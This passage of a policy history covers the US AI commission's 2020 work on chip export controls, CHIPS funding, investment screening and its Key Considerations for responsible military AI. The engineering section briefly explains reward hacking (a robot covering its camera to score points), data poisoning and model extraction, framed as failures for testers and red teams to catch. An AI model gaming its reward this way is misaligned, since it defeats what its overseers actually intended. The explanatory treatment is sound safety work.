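The plan fits the commission's test well for EUV and less well for ArF immersion. Immersion machines make chips from 45 nanometres down to 7, many of which go into cars and household goods. The commission judged chips in this range the most useful for advanced AI, but the leading AI processors of 2020 were already made at 7 nanometres. A ban on every immersion machine would have harmed a large civilian industry, which is partly why the allies never agreed to one.

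### The CHIPS laws

Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020. The act was not the commission's idea, but it included several proposals from the commission's March memo. Both chambers added versions of it to their defence bills in the same week that the July memo reached Congress. The Senate vote was 96 to 4, and the memo is very unlikely to have affected the result.

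The NDAA for fiscal 2021 authorised grants for chip factories, a national research centre and work on chip packaging, but it did not fund them and left out the tax credit. Congress added both the funding and the credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing, and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories and their equipment. An American factory could claim the credit on a Dutch lithography machine, much as the commission had wanted. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in July 2025. The next month, the Trump administration converted grants promised to Intel into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company.

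### Controls on machines and chips

The commission also joined an existing campaign to restrict exports of lithography equipment. American officials had pressed the Dutch government in 2019 to stop ASML from sending an EUV machine to SMIC, which never received it. In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, had published a detailed case for equipment controls, which the commission cited. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on the commission. He and Khan both went to work on technology policy in the Biden White House in 2021. Any influence the commission had on the later controls probably came more through people like them than through the memo.

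In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a conference run by Schmidt's successor organisation to the commission that the United States could no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead and needed "as large of a lead as possible". The controls followed on 7 October. They barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and cut off American equipment and services to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

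This departed from the memo because the United States acted before its allies had agreed, and controlled chips as well as the machines that make them. Controlling chips made sense if the goal was to limit Chinese AI straight away, since a company that can import the best processors does not need a domestic factory. But it gave up the leverage the commission had hoped to keep, and it shut Huawei's strongest competitor out of the Chinese market for AI chips.

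Two US allies added their own controls in 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for newer ArF immersion machines in September. ASML could still sell older immersion models to many Chinese customers. The United States restricted sales of some of those models to advanced factories that October, and the Dutch took over the licensing a year later. As a result, China could buy some immersion machines but almost no EUV machines.

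### Did the controls slow Chinese chip-making?

SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, and in August 2023 Huawei put one in its Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had no EUV machine, so it used immersion machines and printed the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. The commission had wrongly stated that EUV was necessary at 7 nanometres and below. TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, had already made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018.

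The controls seem to have made the next steps difficult. Huawei's main phone processors stayed at 7 nanometres for about two years. In December 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a chip made with a newer SMIC process in a Huawei phone, but judged the process well short of TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable advanced chips and got far fewer working chips from each wafer. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. American officials have an interest in saying that their controls work, but even several times that number would be small compared with Nvidia's output.

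There is also good evidence that the controls pushed China to build substitutes. A state fund raised about $47 billion for the chip industry in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Reuters also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

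It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. China had set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and published its plan for self-sufficiency in 2015, long before the controls. The controls probably did change the behaviour of private companies. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer the best foreign machines, and the threat of losing access to them gave the companies a reason to accept worse local ones.

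Chinese companies also stockpiled equipment while they still could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in the first half of 2024. A House committee found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The long gap between announcing controls and getting allies to agree to them made this stockpiling easier, which supports the commission's view that allies have to agree first.

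SMIC was about three generations behind TSMC in 2020 and still two or three behind at the end of 2025. China kept advancing but did not clearly catch up, despite enormous spending. This suggests that the equipment controls slowed China, which is all the commission had promised. The evidence is strongest for EUV lithography, where China's substitute could arrive more than ten years after the blocked sale, and weaker for immersion lithography, where the controls came late and left gaps. The commission's two-generation goal applied to factories on American soil, and the United States had roughly met it by the end of 2025, when Intel was starting production of its most advanced chips in Arizona.

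### Chip sales and model weights since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July and then arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote case-by-case approval into its regulations. The new rule left the equipment controls in place.

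In 2020 the commission recommended something close to selling China chips while withholding the equipment to make them. This gives the United States leverage only if Chinese companies still want to buy the chips. In 2025 the Chinese government, having learned from the years in between, discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted models with published weights, in line with the commission's warning against restricting open-source AI. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Controls on data, the commission's other suggestion, have lasted longer. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted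 bulk transfers of genetic, health and other personal data to China, Russia and four other countries.

### Screening foreign investors

The commission wanted narrow export controls but broad screening of foreign investment. Between 2010 and 2017, Chinese investors had made 81 deals with American AI companies, worth $1.3 billion. A minority stake generally required a filing with CFIUS only if the company made something already under export control. The commission asked Congress to let the Treasury require filings, on a form of one or two pages, when investors from China, Russia and a few other countries took minority stakes in AI and other sensitive technologies. Investors with a good record, and those from allied countries, would get faster treatment. Congress had not passed the filing requirement by early 2026, and in September 2020 the Treasury tied compulsory filings even more closely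 to export licences. President Biden told CFIUS in 2022 to give weight to AI when reviewing deals, but did not require any new filings. The Treasury did more to help trusted investors. It added New Zealand, the commission's first choice, to its list of favoured countries in January 2022, and in 2025 it announced a fast track for investors it already knew, which it was still designing in early 2026.

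## The Key Considerations for responsible development and fielding

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five principles for its AI systems: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps against unintended bias, and "governable" meant, among other things, that people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. The intelligence agencies were still working on their own principles, and some other national security agencies had none. The existing principles also didn't specify which records engineers should keep or which tests they should run.

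In Tab 6, the commission tried to supply instructions, which it called the Key Considerations. It sorted them into five categories and wrote a short version for officials and the public and a long one for technical staff. They cover both development and "fielding", the commission's word for deploying, monitoring and maintaining a system. The commission wanted them adopted by at least the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services, as well as the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

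The practices applied to systems an agency bought as well as those it built, and contract bidders would have to state goals consistent with them. But an agency could weigh each practice against its cost or the risk it created elsewhere. For example, it might skip testing how several AI systems interact if its own system worked alone, or accept a model whose outputs staff could interpret even without a full explanation of each one.

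### Values and thresholds

The first category covers American values and the rule of law, and the commission gave practical measures for each value. An agency could protect privacy by using machine learning on encrypted data, and protect human rights by limiting the storage of observational data beyond its original purpose. To comply with the law of armed conflict, a system should give its operator cues for telling active fighters from civilians and from people who have surrendered.

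One example was the Pentagon's work on a model to identify service members whose health might soon make them ineligible to serve. The commission compared it to a system from the health company Optum that recommended patients for extra care. Optum's system had processed millions of Americans and put Black patients at a substantial disadvantage. The commission thought attention to bias from the start would have produced a fairer system.

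Values also enter through technical settings. A recognition system typically gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alert. The commission argued that this choice is a value judgement. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show a real target, and an agency can choose between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
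|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 90 | 95% | 51% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 87.5% |

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Neither threshold is better on both measures. The low threshold avoids 25 misses but adds 80 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one miss is worse than 3.2 false alarms. Testing the software cannot settle how to weigh the harms from these errors. In a search for shipwreck survivors, a false alarm wastes fuel, while a miss may lead to a death. In an air strike, the system may mistake a family's car for a target.

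In the extended version, the commission wrote that raising the rate of true positives often raises false negatives too, when it should have written false positives. In the example, moving to the low threshold finds more targets and adds false alarms, but it reduces misses. The revised version, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young et al., 2021), repeats the mistake.

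Designers face similar choices when a system has several goals. For software that predicts aircraft faults, they must decide how much weight to give to catching as many faults as possible, raising few false alarms and needing few extra sensors on the aircraft. The commission wanted agencies to document such trade-offs and have experts review them. It also wanted limits on "disallowed outcomes", results that a system must not produce however well they serve its other goals.

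### Engineering practices

Under the second category, an agency would study the hazards of a proposed system with a mixed group of experts before building it. The study would cover privacy, the laws of war and the chance that someone might steal the technology or turn it into a weapon. It could lead the agency to reconsider whether to use AI at all.

The commission recommended that developers record where their data came from, how they built and tested the model, what it was for, which other systems it depended on and when it would need retesting. It also recommended logging the system's operation and its users' behaviour, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. It warned that these records could also help an enemy work out how to attack the system.

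*Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (NSCAI, 2020, short version) distinguishes failures caused by attackers from accidental ones. Attackers might contaminate the training data, extract secret information from a model through careful queries, or tamper with a model while an agency downloads it.

The accidental failures include reward hacking and distributional shift, which AI safety researchers had studied for years. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits a gap between the reward its designers wrote down and the result they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Distributional shift occurs when conditions change and the system cannot adapt, as when a model trained on desert images has to work in snow.

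To find both kinds of failure, agencies would use red teams, groups that deliberately try to break a system or make it violate its rules. Few people had these skills in 2020, so the commission suggested that a whole military service or intelligence agency share one pool of experts. Agencies would also keep an inventory of outside components and a plan for responding to newly discovered flaws in them.

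### System performance and the missing test framework

The third category concerns evidence that a system works. Testers would look for blind spots, check fairness against a stated definition and use data that resembled actual use. They would compare the system with the best current performance, which might be a person's. Where people and software work together, they would measure the whole team's results, because an accurate model can still make a team worse if its users trust it at the wrong moments.

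The commission paid particular attention to AI systems that feed into one another. One system might track and classify objects, a second rank them as targets, and a third match each target with a weapon. The chain can fail even when every part works as designed, because one part may rest on assumptions that another violates. Improving one model can also make the whole chain worse. The commission therefore recommended stress-testing the connections between systems. Because testers cannot foresee every combination, such as a link set up at short notice with an ally's system, it also recommended that agencies monitor combined systems in use.

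Three recommendations in Tab 1 were meant to equip the Defense Department for such testing. The department traditionally tested a system near the end of development, which suits AI poorly because an AI system's software and surroundings keep changing. The commission wanted a common testing framework within six months of the secretary of defense ordering one. The framework would set data standards, explain how to write testable requirements, and state when a system needed retesting. Different parts of the department could then compare results for similar tools.

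The other two recommendations were for shared tools that combine simulation with live trials, and for independent test beds for commercial products. Non-profit research centres would run the test beds because they had no products to sell. The commission expected the department would not let safety-critical systems learn on their own in the field. It pointed to Tesla, which gathered data from its customers' cars, updated its models centrally and tested each change before sending it out.

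The department took far longer than six months. It published a department-wide manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible for the manual to 46 people, about half its previous size. In December 2025, in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, Congress told the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, with a deadline in 2027.

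### People, handoffs and oversight

In the fourth category, on human-AI interaction, the commission sensibly warned against relying on a person's approval to make an AI system safe, because people often defer to a computer and get into the habit of confirming its results without checking them. The commission wanted agencies to assign each human task to a named individual and to audit the person and the machine together. The system should show the confidence level of its results and alert its operator when conditions differ greatly from those in its training.

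Transferring control between a person and a machine creates its own danger. A person who suddenly has to take over may freeze, because the brain needs time to understand the situation. When the machine takes over, it may wrongly infer what the person was trying to do. Agencies would set rules for when and how each handoff happens. Operators would learn what error rates mean and take refresher courses when a model changed, since an update can make a familiar system behave differently.

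The fifth category is accountability and governance. An agency would record who was responsible for operating each system and who enforced the rules on its use. Staff could take concerns to an ombudsman, and people affected by a system could challenge its conclusions. If a soldier used an AI-enabled weapon and the result broke the laws of war, a military tribunal should be able to reconstruct what had happened. The commission accepted that the necessary records would make systems more expensive.

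The Key Considerations are weakest on outside oversight. The commission acknowledged that self-assessment might not be enough and that no external body was specifically responsible for overseeing AI in national security. It hoped that Congress would ask hard questions and that better records would help outside auditors, but it did not propose a new body. The agencies would have judged their own compliance, often on secret programmes that few outsiders could examine.

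### The Montreal review and the room to opt out

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, held a public workshop on the document in September 2020 and sent the commission its review in January 2021. The review, *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception*, strongly endorsed the document. The reviewers had seen more than 100 sets of AI principles, most of which had little practical detail, and thought this one was unusually useful.

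The Commission worried mainly that too much leeway would let agencies apply different standards, though strict rules might hamper them. It wanted measurable targets, a dedicated budget line, and named people in every agency in charge of carrying out the practices. It also wanted agencies to publish their documentation unless national security prevented it. Other recommendations included a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, and clear ways to deactivate a failing system, which the Defense Department's "governable" principle already called for.

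The reviewers also warned that strict requirements in government contracts could drive out some bidders and reduce competition, a risk the commission had overlooked. They suggested that the government share its testing tools publicly so that more companies could meet the requirements.

The review was less independent than it might appear. Its lead author, Abhishek Gupta, also worked at Microsoft, as did Eric Horvitz, the commissioner in charge of the ethics work. The criticisms could still be right, and several of them would have made contractors' work harder.

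The commission gave agencies so much freedom because the risks of an AI system depend heavily on its use and because best practice was changing quickly. A rule that makes sense for a weapon may be pointless for software that sorts invoices. But the commission called its practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling", and they are a weak minimum if an agency can decide which of them apply, especially when that agency is in a hurry to use the system.

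The commission could have asked agencies for a written reason whenever they skipped one of the Key Considerations, as with the security approvals in Tab 1. This would have kept the agencies' flexibility and given Congress or an inspector general a record to check.

### Revisions and the law on buying ethical AI

The July memo included a table matching the recommended practices to the Defense Department's five principles. According to the commission, every practice and every principle had at least one match. Other agencies could use the table as a model, or as guidance if they had no principles of their own. In October, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) again presented a table covering only the Defense Department's principles, this time to show how shared practices could build trust within NATO and help allies' systems work together.

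The commission included an updated version of the Key Considerations in its final report of March 2021. This is the clearest example of the document's influence, though only on the commission's own work. Horvitz and colleagues wrote that its ideas were "instrumental" in the report's chapters on justified confidence in AI systems and on privacy and civil rights. They published their own version of the Key Considerations in April.

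The revision was modest. Horvitz and colleagues asked for an explicit analysis of disallowed outcomes during development and for policies prohibiting them. They also wanted agencies to publish documentation where feasible, as the Montreal reviewers had urged, but did not credit the review. In many places they replaced "American values" with "democratic values", which may have been easier for allies to accept.

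Congress meanwhile addressed part of the same problem in section 235 of the NDAA for fiscal 2021. According to GreaterWrong's summary, the section gave the secretary of defense 180 days to assess whether the department had the skills and resources to ensure that the AI it bought was ethically and responsibly developed, and then 30 days to brief Congress. The section did not set a standard for suppliers.

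The memo probably did not inspire this provision. It was already section 248 of the House bill, as Bill Sponsor shows, and the House passed that bill the day before the commission sent its memo. In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy'* (2021), Alka Patel, the ethics chief of the Pentagon's AI centre, said the act's new requirements could support the department's work on its principles. She pointed to section 235 and to section 233, which created a board to advise the centre on ethics and other matters.

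### Military and intelligence rules since 2020

The intelligence agencies published their own principles and a more detailed ethics framework on 23 July 2020, one day after the memo. The commission had consulted federal agencies while drafting, so either side may have influenced the other. In December President Trump issued principles for AI across the government, but his order exempted defence and national security systems, the commission's main concern.

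The Defense Department built its later guidance on its own five principles. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them in May 2021, and the department issued an implementation plan in June 2022 and a toolkit for project teams in November 2023. In January 2023, a revised directive on autonomous weapons required the use of AI in such weapons to be consistent with the principles. Much of this guidance resembles the Key Considerations, but documentation, realistic testing and clear responsibility were common advice by then, so the resemblance alone does not show that the department took that advice from the commission.

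President Biden's October 2024 framework for AI in national security systems came closer to the commission's aim of consistent practice across agencies. It banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For other high-impact uses, it required risk assessments, realistic testing, staff training and continued monitoring. Agencies' chief AI officers could waive these requirements but had to track and report any waivers, which made opting out harder than it would have been under the commission's plan.

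The second Trump administration changed the emphasis with an AI strategy, issued by Hegseth in January 2026, that put speed first and called for "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI. Hegseth ordered officials to add terms allowing "any lawful use" to AI contracts, and set up a board that could waive internal requirements that slowed the adoption of AI. Under those contract terms, a supplier cannot hold the department to ethical limits stricter than the law, so the department's own rules matter more.

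Many of those rules formally remained in place in early 2026. The administration had not publicly withdrawn the five principles or Biden's national security framework, and the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons was still in force. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force and calls for rigorous testing. The Key Considerations never became binding on any agency.
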